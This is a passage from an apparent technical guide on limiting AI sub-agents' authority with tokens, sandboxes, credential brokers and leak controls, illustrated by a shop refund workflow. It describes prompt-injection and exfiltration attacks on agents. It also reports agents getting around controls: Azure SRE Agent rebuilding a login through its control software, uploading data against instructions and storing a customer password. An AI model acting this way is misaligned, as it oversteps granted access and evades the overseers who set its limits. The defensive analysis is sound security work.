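The orchestrator gives the sub-agent the token number, the text of both limits, and *s*₂. The sub-agent can add another limit by calculating *s*₃. To remove the $120 limit, it would need *s*₁, which it can't calculate from *s*₂. The payment system knows *k*, so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the result. But anyone who can check a macaroon has *k*, so they can also forge one. This is acceptable for a shop with one payment system, but risky if several companies have to check the same token.

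Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks, and a holder can narrow the token's authority by adding a block. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain but can't use that key to forge one.

| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token? | The authorisation server | Any holder | Any holder |
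| Who can check it? | The resource, using the server's public key or by asking the server | Anyone with the secret key, who could also forge tokens | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Does narrowing require a server? | Yes | No | No |
| Does anyone see every delegation as it happens? | Yes, the server | No | No |

OAuth's main weakness for agents is in long chains of token exchanges. An exchanged token can list the agents that acted earlier, but the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking that list between exchanges, as *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The draft proposes six sets of rules.

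OAuth is still the easiest choice for most companies. According to *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026), no major identity provider natively supported macaroons or Biscuit in March 2026. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, an identity provider.

Kolhe also describes a demonstration by the security team Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without telling the user. A narrower token for the research agent wouldn't have prevented this trade, because the assistant made it with its own authority. Kolhe presents narrower tokens for sub-agents as part of the answer, and an orchestrator that reads their replies should have its authority limited too.

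### Binding a token to its holder

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever has it. If the token leaks into a log file, the service can't distinguish the thief from the legitimate client, as WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) points out. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to bind the token to a key:

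1. The sub-agent creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
2. With each request, the sub-agent sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the time, the web address of the request and an identifier that the sub-agent uses only once.
3. The payment system checks the proof against the key named in the token, and can refuse a proof it has already seen.

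Someone who copies only the token can't create new proofs, but an attacker who controls the sub-agent's runtime can. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains the amount and order number, so the payment system has to check those against the token's limits.

Binding also makes a ban on further delegation more effective. A sub-agent with a bearer token can forward it to another agent, and a rule that counts recorded delegations won't count the transfer. If the token is bound to a key, the other agent needs the key as well, or has to send each request through the sub-agent. Relaying is hard to prevent, but the relayed requests are subject to the same limits.

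### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which adds identities, delegation records and links to MCP and A2A to the Biscuit format. A token for a chain of agents has three kinds of block:

- **Authority.** The person or system that starts the task signs this block. It sets the permitted tools, the budget ceiling, the expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
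- **Delegation.** Each agent that passes on the work adds one of these. It names the giver and the receiver, narrows the limits and states a purpose.
- **Completion.** The agent that did the work can add a hash of the result and the cost. By default this is only the agent's own claim, though the delegating agent or an outside party can check the result and sign as well.

In Prakash's example, the authority block permits the use of any tool and spending of up to $5. An orchestrator then allows a research agent to search, browse and spend up to 50 cents, and the research agent allows a temporary helper to search and spend up to 10 cents. The helper reports that it spent 3 cents.

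Checking a token is fast. A simple token for one step took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. A chain of five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds in either language. In ten runs with two agents and a live language model, creating, delegating and verifying tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one computer, so these times leave out the delays of a real network.

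Prakash then tried six attacks 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The verifier applies the same fixed rules every time, so this is closer to six results than to 600. A compromised agent could also avoid each of the rules with a slightly different action:

| Attack that AIP rejected | Did an ordinary signed token stop it? | What a compromised agent could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | Yes | Misuse a tool inside the grant |
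| Delegating more times than allowed | No | Relay requests for another agent |
| Using an expired token | Yes | Use the token before it expires |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Yes | Sign with a stolen key |
| Delegating without stating a purpose | No | State a false purpose |
| Altering a token | Yes | Present a genuine token copied from another agent |

Prakash states in the threat model that AIP doesn't address misuse within the granted limits, stolen private keys, or agents that collude within their limits. An attacker can also replay a captured token before it expires, and AIP relies on short token lifetimes and protecting the connection to reduce that risk. Requiring proof of possession, as DPoP does, would help with copied tokens.

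The test shows that AIP enforces the limits in a token, including limits on delegation that an ordinary signed token can't express. Whoever writes the grant still has to make those limits tight enough. An AIP token for refunds of up to $200 on any order would pass every check in the table and still expose the shop to a loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prakash compared AIP only with unsigned requests and ordinary signed tokens, and left a comparison with a working OAuth system for later.

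### A ceiling on each token does not cap the total

Suppose an orchestrator has a grant of $5 and gives 20 sub-agents 50 cents each. Every new token is narrower than the original, so every token is valid. If all the sub-agents spend their full amount, the total is:

20 × $0.50 = $10

This is twice the original grant, but it doesn't break the attenuation rule, which compares each token with the one it came from and never adds up tokens from the same source. Prakash states that AIP's budgets are per-token ceilings rather than running balances, and leaves tracking the total to the runtime. AIP's verifier doesn't track spending, so even one sub-agent could spend its 50 cents repeatedly unless something else keeps count.

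The orchestrator could divide the $5 among the sub-agents, giving each 25 cents. But a compromised orchestrator could still issue any number of tokens, and a sub-agent that needed 40 cents would fail while others left their shares unspent.

A shared counter solves both problems. The payment system keeps one total for the original grant and updates it for every token derived from that grant:

if spent + amount ≤ limit, add the amount to "spent" and pay; otherwise refuse

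The payment system has to check and update the total in a single step. Suppose the sub-agents have spent $4.60 and two requests for 40 cents arrive together. If the system checks both before it records either, both appear to fit and the total reaches $5.40. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions across a session. Zhou and Zhang note that its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time.

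The grant for one refund on order 81 also needs a counter, because it limits the total number of refunds. Using a token doesn't change it, so the payment system has to record that it has already paid. It also has to recognise a legitimate retry. If the confirmation gets lost and the sub-agent sends the same request again, the system should return the earlier result instead of paying twice.

Every payment must reach the counter, which removes some of the benefit of tokens that anyone can check offline. This matters little for the shop, because every refund already goes through one payment system. It would be harder for agents that spend money at several companies, because the companies would have to share a counter or each receive a fixed part of the budget.

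Sub-agents can do more harm by combining their permissions. For example, if one may read customers' addresses and another may email outsiders, together they could leak the addresses. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining how permissions combine across a company's agents before anyone deploys them. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations to the limits for each role and task.

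### When nobody knows what the task will need

The refund on order 81 is an easy case because the shop knows the order and the amount in advance. A customer might instead write, "My last few deliveries were wrong, please sort it out." The sub-agent would have to find the orders, perhaps check with the delivery company, and decide between a refund and a replacement. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. A grant that covers every possibility is far too broad, but a narrow one may block legitimate work.

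MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, starts the agent with no permissions and adds them as its plan develops:

1. The agent submits a plan listing the functions it wants to call.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
3. If the agent doesn't already have these permissions, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
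4. MiniScope checks each call and forwards permitted ones with the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

The second step is an optimisation problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let the cost of a permission be the number of functions it opens. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

while making sure that at least one selected permission covers each planned call. Simply choosing the narrowest permission for each call and adding them up doesn't always give the best answer, because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one route.

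An exact calculation finds the smallest set of permissions more reliably than a language model does. Commercial models found it 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. But counting functions is a crude measure of risk, because a permission that opens one dangerous function counts as less risky than one that opens five harmless ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set.

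Approvals are the larger burden. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At the same rates, the shop's 10,000 daily jobs would produce 1,800 to 6,000 questions. If each took ten seconds to answer, staff would spend 5 to 17 hours a day on them. People who see that many requests may also start approving them without reading, a risk Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Refund jobs are much more alike than a person's emails, so a written rule could probably handle most of these questions.

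MiniScope's limits are also fairly coarse. Once a user grants a permission, MiniScope doesn't stop the agent from calling the same function with different arguments. For the shop, this would be like the grant that allows refunds on any order. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking arguments as an extension and leave multi-agent systems for future work.

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that does check arguments. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, then compares the old and new policies. If the new policy permits only actions that the old one permitted, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. When the sub-agent learns that the customer is owed $120, Progent could lower the limit from $200 to $120 without approval. Adding order 80 would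 need approval, however convincing the customer's message was.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2% with a mixture of handwritten and model-written policies. On another benchmark, a fully automatic version cut it from 70.3% to 7.3%. The automatic version depends on a model to write a sensible first policy, because the solver can check whether a change adds authority but not whether the first policy granted too much.

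A system can also achieve a low attack rate by refusing everything. Some strict controls on how agents use untrusted data have reduced AgentDojo task completion by up to 30%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers also report how often a system refuses legitimate actions, how much work it creates for users, and how much delay it adds.

For the customer with several wrong deliveries, the shop can avoid much of this trade-off by separating the investigation from the payment. The sub-agent first gets a token that only lets it read this customer's recent orders. It then proposes specific refunds. A written rule or a member of staff checks each proposal against the order and delivery records instead of relying on the sub-agent's explanation. Once a refund is approved, the shop issues a token for it that specifies the exact order, amount and card.

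The payment token can go to a separate program that never reads the customer's message. This adds a step to handling every complaint, and the investigating sub-agent can still see customer data that it might leak. But an attacker who takes over that sub-agent gets no credential that can make a payment.

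## Isolating the sub-agent and keeping credentials out of its reach

Separating the investigation from the payment works only if the investigating sub-agent can't find a payment credential elsewhere. Suppose it shares a server with another sub-agent that pays suppliers and holds a token for payments of up to $5,000. An attacker who takes over the investigating sub-agent and can read the other's files can copy that token. Binding the token to a key adds little protection if the key is stored in those files too, because the attacker can use it to produce a valid proof of possession and the payment system will accept the token.

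A sub-agent may also be able to reach a system without using its token. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, warns that an agent can bypass every check on its proposals if its runtime still holds a standing credential for the production system. Microsoft had a related problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) report that when they blocked an action in one tool, the agent could still perform it through another execution channel. They have since closed that gap.

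To close such routes, a builder can work in this order:

1. Separate each sub-agent from its siblings and from the software that supervises it.
2. Deny all network access, then allow only the destinations the job needs.
3. Restrict which files the sub-agent can read and write.
4. Protect configuration files that other programs load outside the sandbox.
5. Move secrets to a credential broker, a separate service that uses them for approved requests without showing them to the agent.
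6. Discard the whole environment when the job ends.

Separation comes first because a file or network rule is of little use if the sub-agent can switch off the program that enforces it.

### Choosing a boundary

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact the network. Each request it makes to the kernel is known as a system call. Sandboxes differ in which kernel handles those calls and in what an attacker would have to break to escape the sandbox.

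| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an escape reaches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions: the host's kernel refuses certain files and system calls | The kernel | The host and everything else on it | Very low, with start-up in milliseconds |
| Container: the program gets its own view of files and processes | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Low, but someone has to prepare an image |
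| gVisor: a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, intercepts the system calls | The kernel, but only indirectly | gVisor's own process, then the host's kernel | 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads |
| Small virtual machine (microVM): the program gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The processor and the program that runs the virtual machine | That program, then the host | A few hundred milliseconds to start |
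| Confidential virtual machine: the processor also shields its memory from the host | The processor and its firmware | The host, but not the memory of other confidential machines | About 18 seconds to start in one test, and special hardware |

These figures come from different systems, so they give only a rough idea of the overhead. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox built from process restrictions, sets a goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds and argues that a container takes disproportionately long to prepare for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. The gVisor figures are from *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, which considers the connection delay negligible because the model takes between half a second and three seconds to answer. The 18-second figure comes from Bodea and colleagues' tests of Omega.

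*SideKernel* (2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS. It explains that the main advantage of a virtual machine is that the agent's system calls go to a stripped-down kernel inside it, so an attacker has to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, before reaching the host. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than microVMs, but leaves open whether macOS's built-in process restrictions are also weaker. Processes under those restrictions share the host's kernel, but the rules are enforced inside that kernel.

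No single boundary is reliable enough. Agents have already used bugs and configuration mistakes to escape both containers and virtual machines (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, *Airlock*, 2026). Builders therefore combine boundaries, for example by applying process restrictions inside a microVM.

These boundaries are easier to defend if the sub-agent can't run arbitrary code. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a team that spent six months testing agents for weaknesses calls code execution the highest-impact risk and advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible. Allowing only listed commands gives weak protection, because a routine command that installs a package can run whatever code the package contains. The shop's investigating sub-agent only needs to read orders and propose refunds, so it can have two narrow tools and no command line.

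Azure SRE Agent needs to run code, and in its first design that code ran on the same machine as the software that controlled the agent. During a test, the agent's GitHub login expired. The agent read the control software's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials for later use. Microsoft now keeps the agent's reasoning loop in one runtime and gives each agent a microVM for its tools and the code it writes. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start programs, but it can't read or change the software that controls it.

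Many products lack this separation. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process boundary as the agents it governs. The paper adds that checking a tool's parameters can't control what another program does once the tool starts it. Operating system rules apply to those child programs too, which is why NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) recommends enforcing file and network limits at that level.

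### Denying network access by default

A sub-agent with open internet access can send out anything it can read, and an attacker can use the connection to control it directly. NVIDIA's guidance therefore makes network limits one of three mandatory controls. In the red team's tests, these limits made attacks slower and less reliable. Without a direct connection, the testers could act only by conversing with the agent, which sometimes began refusing their requests.

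An agent may also leak data without any attacker. Azure SRE Agent once had to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it found a free online text-recognition service and uploaded the image. Its instructions prohibited sending such data, but no network control blocked the upload. The image was only a test, but it could have contained a customer's details.

The shop's investigating sub-agent needs access to the order database, the delivery records and perhaps a model provider. The network should block its connections to everything else, and that rule has to be enforced on a machine or in a process that the sub-agent can't change.

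A list of approved names isn't enough by itself. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source sandbox that runs each job in a microVM with no network card. The microVM can only pass requests to a proxy on the host, and the proxy closes several gaps:

- **Name lookups.** Before connecting to a website, a computer normally asks a name server for its address. An agent could hide data in the name it asks about, so the microVM can't make lookups. The proxy makes them, and it looks up an unlisted name only after someone has approved it.
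- **Internal addresses.** An approved name could point to a machine inside the company, or to the metadata service from which cloud servers fetch their own credentials. The proxy refuses both, even if the name is on the list.
- **Changing addresses.** A name could point to a safe address during the check and a dangerous one a moment later. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked.
- **Mismatched names.** An encrypted connection states which site it wants. The proxy refuses the connection if that name differs from the one in the original request.

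When an agent in Tracekit Box asks for an unlisted site, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. NVIDIA recommends a new approval each time, because one approval for many later connections is too broad. But people may approve frequent requests carelessly, as with MiniScope's confirmations. The shop knows in advance which systems a refund involves, so it can refuse unlisted destinations without asking anyone.

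It should also check how the network is configured. Mehta and Agarwal describe an Azure SRE Agent that blocks outgoing connections by default, but Microsoft's *Network integration* lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode and recommends it only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. A customer who read only Mehta and Agarwal's description could leave the network open by mistake.

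Default-deny networking doesn't stop a sub-agent from sending stolen data to a destination on the approved list, which needs separate controls.

### Restricting files and protecting configuration

NVIDIA recommends letting an agent freely use its own working folder, except for configuration files, and denying access elsewhere unless a rule or a person allows it. A company-wide list of forbidden files overrides these permissions, so a tired employee can't approve access to those files.

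This guidance requires blocking writes outside the working folder but only recommends blocking reads. It deals mainly with coding assistants on developers' computers. For sub-agents that share a server, blocking reads is just as important as blocking writes, because an attacker needs only read access to copy the neighbouring sub-agent's $5,000 token.

Configuration files need stricter protection because other programs act on them. A coding assistant's settings may include "hooks", commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when a user sends a prompt. The settings for a local MCP server include the command that starts it. These commands often run outside the sandbox, so a sub-agent confined to its sandbox could add a command to one of these files and wait for another program to run it with full access to the host. It could also change a file of standing instructions and influence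 every later session.

For this reason, NVIDIA says that an agent must never change such files, even with a user's approval. Only a person should be able to change them, by editing them directly. The rule also covers configuration files inside the agent's working folder, where a sandbox would normally allow writing.

Tracekit Box never lets the agent write to the real project. The agent works on a copy from which the software has removed files that usually contain passwords or keys. When the job ends, the agent's changes come out as a list. A separate signing service checks every file on the list, and if it rejects any of them, the host writes nothing. Changes to automated builds, hooks or the sandbox's own settings require separate permission. The refund investigator can return just a short record with an order number, an amount and a reason, so it doesn't need to write files outside its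 sandbox.

### Putting secrets in a credential broker

Keeping a password in the sandbox is unsafe even with network limits, because an attacker may want to use it at a permitted destination. For example, a compromised sub-agent that can contact the payment system and read the payment password can make payments. The NVIDIA red team also got secrets out when the network was closed, by getting agents to print them in the chat. The team found login tokens in environment variables, code repositories and command histories.

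With a credential broker, the sub-agent never has the secret:

1. The sub-agent receives a placeholder, a random string that has no value outside the system.
2. It puts the placeholder in a request where the password would normally go.
3. The broker, running outside the sandbox, checks the destination and the requested action.
4. If the request is within the limits, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request on.
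5. The broker returns the response, after removing the credential if the other system has repeated it.

Existing programs can work mostly as before because the placeholder they send looks like a password. Microsoft's version restricts each placeholder to one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A placeholder for uploading code to one GitHub repository doesn't work for another.

The check on the requested action matters most for the refund, because a broker that only checked the destination would add the payment credential to any request for the payment system, including a $5,000 supplier payment. The broker therefore also has to check each request against the sub-agent's grant. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a broker of this kind, about 160 lines of code, that checks the limits in a capability token before every tool call. Four attacks, including token theft and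 an attack from a compromised sub-agent, succeeded in the default runtime and failed with the broker in place. Four scenarios are too few to show how the broker would perform against an attacker looking for gaps, but they show that the checks don't need a complicated program or a language model.

A broker can't make up for a credential that has excessive permissions. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) used their own judgment to score several risks out of 25 before and after adding a broker. The risk of someone sending a credential to the wrong website fell from 20 to 4, but the risk from a credential with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, whose product they were assessing, so the less favorable second result is perhaps more convincing.

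Secrets can also enter the sandbox as ordinary data. Azure SRE Agent once found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. No broker could have prevented this, because the password was in a file the agent was allowed to read. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before those results reach the model, but it can only remove secrets it detects.

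The broker is now a valuable target because it holds every secret that the shop has taken away from its agents. Like PCM's signer, it should run where no agent can reach its files or memory. An assessor should check this directly, as Microsoft's documentation shows. One passage in its *Security overview* says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, while another says that the network proxy attaches tokens and that tool code never handles them. If the first is literally true, malicious code in that process might be able to copy the token. Inspecting a running tool process would show which passage is right.

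### Discarding the environment

After the job, the shop should delete the sandbox and start the next job from a clean copy. This removes any malicious programs an attacker left behind, along with customer data and secrets that would otherwise accumulate. In Tracekit Box, changes outside the working folder exist only in memory and disappear with the microVM, which stops after an hour by default. Azure SRE Agent also cleans up during a job by starting a new process for every tool call, then ending that process and any others it started.

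Start-up time depends on the isolation boundary. If a microVM takes 0.2 seconds to start, the shop's 10,000 daily jobs would need about 33 minutes of start-up time a day. Confidential virtual machines, at 18 seconds each, would need 50 hours a day, spread across many machines. The shop could start some in advance so that customers don't have to wait.

Deleting the sandbox doesn't remove what the sub-agent saved elsewhere. Azure SRE Agent's memory files, for example, persist between sessions. If a prompt injection gets into such a file, even a clean microVM will load it. The investigating sub-agent can do its job without long-term memory, so the safest choice is not to give it any. The shop should also copy logs out of the sandbox while the job runs, because deleting the sandbox would otherwise destroy the evidence of an attack.

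### Airlock: keeping the rules outside the agent's machine

All of these controls depend on the software that enforces them. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source agent runtime, puts much of that software in a separate supervisor. The sandbox restricts file access and system calls, and these rules can't change after the sandbox starts. The supervisor checks network requests and replaces placeholders with real credentials, under rules that an operator can update during the job.

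The sandbox and the supervisor are often two containers on the same machine. An attacker who escapes from the sandbox and takes over the kernel can then change the supervisor's rules and read its credentials.

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues built from OpenShell, runs the agent and its tools in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, and trusted firmware lets it share memory only with the supervisor's machine. Every file request and network connection therefore has to go through the supervisor.

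When the agent tries to open a connection, the request goes to the supervisor, which checks the destination and the type of request. If the rules allow it, the supervisor makes the connection from its own machine and adds the real credential. The supervisor's machine also holds the disk and checks each file request before serving it. An attacker with full control of the agent's kernel can send any request, but can't change how the supervisor answers.

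The supervisor also records file requests and connections, and sends the records to an outside ledger that doesn't allow changes. A new encrypted web connection can't open until the ledger has confirmed the record of that connection. The supervisor sends file records in batches, every two seconds by default.

| What the attacker controls | File and network rules | Credentials | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
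| The agent's machine, including its kernel | Still apply | Unreadable, and usable only in permitted requests | Intact |
| The agent's machine and the host | Still apply, though the host can stop both machines | Unreadable in the supervisor's memory | Intact |
| The supervisor's machine | No longer apply | Exposed | Records already in the ledger survive, but the last few seconds of file records may not |

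These guarantees depend on the processor's protections and the supervisor's code working correctly. They cover memory but not stored data, so someone who controls the host might read the disk or replace it with an older copy unless the shop adds separate disk protection.

Airlock doesn't separate sub-agents from each other by default, because an agent's sub-agents run on the same virtual machine as the agent. The supervisor can apply different file rules to different user accounts, but it relies on the agent's kernel to report which account made a request. An attacker who controls that kernel could present one sub-agent's request as another's. To protect the $5,000 token from other sub-agents, the shop would have to give each sub-agent its own pair of machines or keep the token with the supervisor.

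#### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with the required Arm technology was available when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board where software imitated the missing hardware features. They compared Airlock with OpenShell running in one confidential virtual machine.

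| Operation | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk immediately | 35% fewer per second |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | More than twice as long |
| Data transfer through a socket, the channel between the two machines | 51% to 70% lower throughput |
| A complete agent task | 7% longer, or 11% with the ledger |

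The summary of *Airlock* reports losses of under 15% for file operations and small messages, but small writes that must reach the disk immediately lose more. The large drop in throughput has little effect on a complete task, because the agent spends over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The task figures are averages over 12 tasks with six runs each, and Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

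A 7% slowdown would matter little for the refund, but the figures come from a simulated processor, and real hardware could be faster or slower. The security argument is based on the design, and the published evaluation measures speed rather than resistance to attack.

#### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock doesn't cover misuse of permitted services. If the rules let the sub-agent contact the payment system, the supervisor will pass on a harmful request that satisfies those rules. Airlock also doesn't cover physical attacks, and TEE.fail used one to defeat similar protections on Intel and AMD processors.

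Some covert channels also remain, which are ways to pass information through something nobody designed for communication. For example, a compromised agent could vary the timing of its operations so that malicious software on the host can read a message in the pattern. The attacker would have to control both the agent's machine and the host, so the shop should worry less about this than about an overly broad payment rule.

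### Testing that the limits work

An assessor should try forbidden actions from inside the sub-agent's sandbox and confirm that they fail, because the sandbox may not enforce its written policy. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a configuration mistake gave models in an outside company's test environment internet access, although everyone involved believed the models were offline.

Kenney and colleagues' test of Corvic's broker is a useful example to follow. They wrote down the expected result of each of 16 checks before running it, and they included actions that should succeed as well as ones that should fail. If the network tests had covered only forbidden connections, a broken network would have passed them all. All 16 checks gave the expected security result. For example, a logged-in request to GitHub succeeded, and there were no credentials in the sandbox's environment variables or in 12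 places where passwords are commonly stored.

One connection to another service failed because someone had configured the broker to send the credential in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't complete its task, so an assessor should test each service separately.

For the shop, the tests could look like this. The assessor uses harmless marker files and dummy credentials instead of real secrets.

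| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read order 81 with the permitted tool | Succeeds |
| Read a marker file in another sub-agent's folder | Refused |
| Write a file outside the working folder | Refused |
| Change a hook, an MCP setting or a standing-instruction file | Refused, even inside the working folder |
| Connect to an unlisted website by name and by numeric address | Refused |
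| Look up a unique name under a domain the assessor owns | No lookup reaches the assessor's name server |
| Request credentials from the cloud metadata service | Refused |
| Search environment variables, files and process memory for the dummy credential | Not found |
| Send an approved request that needs the credential | Succeeds |
| Send the placeholder to a permitted test server that repeats what it receives | The real credential doesn't appear |
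| Use the placeholder again, or for another order | Refused |
| Look for a file that the previous job left behind | Not found |

The assessor should repeat the forbidden actions through every tool the sub-agent has, and from a child program that one of those tools starts. This would catch the kind of gap that Microsoft found, where an action blocked in one tool was still possible another way. Repeating the actions with administrator rights inside the sandbox is also worthwhile, since an attacker may gain those rights.

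The assessor should check each refusal against records outside the sandbox, because a compromised tool could display an error after the connection succeeded. The firewall's log or the assessor's own test server can confirm that nothing arrived. A timeout is weaker evidence than an explicit refusal. In Kenney and colleagues' test, requests to two cloud metadata services timed out after six seconds, which shows only that the sandbox couldn't reach them during that run.

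These tests are quick enough to run after every change. Ghosh's project automatically runs 13 checks on a real microVM in 28.5 seconds, including one for the metadata address and one for a misplaced credential. OpenAI is going further by investing in models that continuously probe its sandboxes with simulated attacks, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The shop could start with the fixed list and block the release of any new sandbox version that fails it.

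## Stopping leaks through destinations the sub-agent may contact

A sandbox can pass all of those tests and still leak customer data. A network allowlist controls where a sub-agent may connect, but not what it sends there. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it, and that using an outside service to process the document discloses it to that service.

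Suppose the shop's investigating sub-agent uses a document tool to read scanned delivery receipts. The tool sends each scan to an outside text-recognition service, so the shop has to allowlist that service. If the tool adds a customer's address to the same request, the firewall will let the request through because the destination is approved.

### Two ways to hide data in a permitted request

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, by Yichiet and colleagues, demonstrates this kind of leak with a document tool that has a valid signature and does its advertised job. An agent uses the tool to read a salary sheet, and a hidden routine keeps a copy in the tool's memory. Later, the agent uses the tool to read an invoice. The tool sends the invoice to a text-recognition service that is allowed to receive financial documents but not personnel files, and the hidden routine attaches the salary sheet to the request.

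This attack carries data from one call to the next. Starting a fresh process for every call would stop it, because the new process would have no copy of the salary sheet.

A tool can also mix data within a single call. Suppose the agent asks it to annotate the invoice and supplies the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but the text-recognition service is allowed to receive only the invoice. A hidden routine in the tool can copy the salary sheet into the request to the service. Running the call in a fresh process doesn't prevent this, because the process needs both documents to do the job. In a variant of this attack, the routine copies data from files that the tool has permission to read but doesn't need for the call.

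### The test against MCPGuard-Dynamic

MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta open-sourced in May 2026, limits the files, programs and network destinations that an MCP tool can use. Four of its seven configurations enforce these limits with small programs that run checks inside the kernel.

Yichiet and colleagues gave it a narrow policy and ran a session of six calls. The agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to the text-recognition service and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. Each protected document contained a random marker that the researchers could look for in the outgoing data. They ran each version of the tool three times in every configuration.

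| Version of the tool | Runs with a leak, kernel checks on | Runs with a leak, kernel checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data directly to an unlisted host | 0 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps data from earlier calls and adds it to a permitted request | 12 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Adds files that the call didn't need to a permitted request | 12 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Has no hidden code | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Both hidden transfers succeeded in every trial across all seven configurations. One configuration reapplied the policy at each call, but this didn't help because the tool's process and memory stayed in place. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, since it is meant to block unlisted destinations but not meant to check which documents go to the permitted ones.

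The researchers also had a language model write malicious variants of another tool, and kept the 91 that leaked data without any defense in place. A similar network allowlist stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. The overall block rate of 78% depends on how many variants of each kind the researchers included. An attacker who knows about the allowlist can always choose a permitted host.

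Inspecting tools before use is not a reliable alternative. The researchers wrote 52 malicious releases by hand, and after they disguised the code, a scan of it flagged only one. A trial run with decoy data flagged 28, but it missed some routines that wait for a later call or a particular document.

### Germline execution

The remedy that Yichiet and colleagues propose, germline execution, doesn't try to find hidden code. It limits the data that each running copy of a tool receives. The organisation that runs the agent labels every item and gives every destination a clearance, which is the set of labels it may see. An item *x* may go to a destination *d* only if:

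label(*x*) ⊆ clearance(*d*)

In the example, the invoice has the label {finance} and the salary sheet has the label {personnel}. The text-recognition service has the clearance {finance}, and the agent has {finance, personnel}. A call that uses both documents then works as follows:

1. When someone installs the tool, the platform checks its signature and starts it in a restricted process called the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives any user data.
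2. For each call, a trusted program called the broker looks up the destinations that the tool's signed manifest lists for that function, and adds the agent, which will receive the result. It groups them by what they may see. Here, the service and the agent are in separate groups.
3. The broker checks that the germline has no open channel or shared memory through which data could enter. It then forks the germline, which means making a running copy of it, to serve the text-recognition service. This copy receives the invoice but only the name of the salary sheet.
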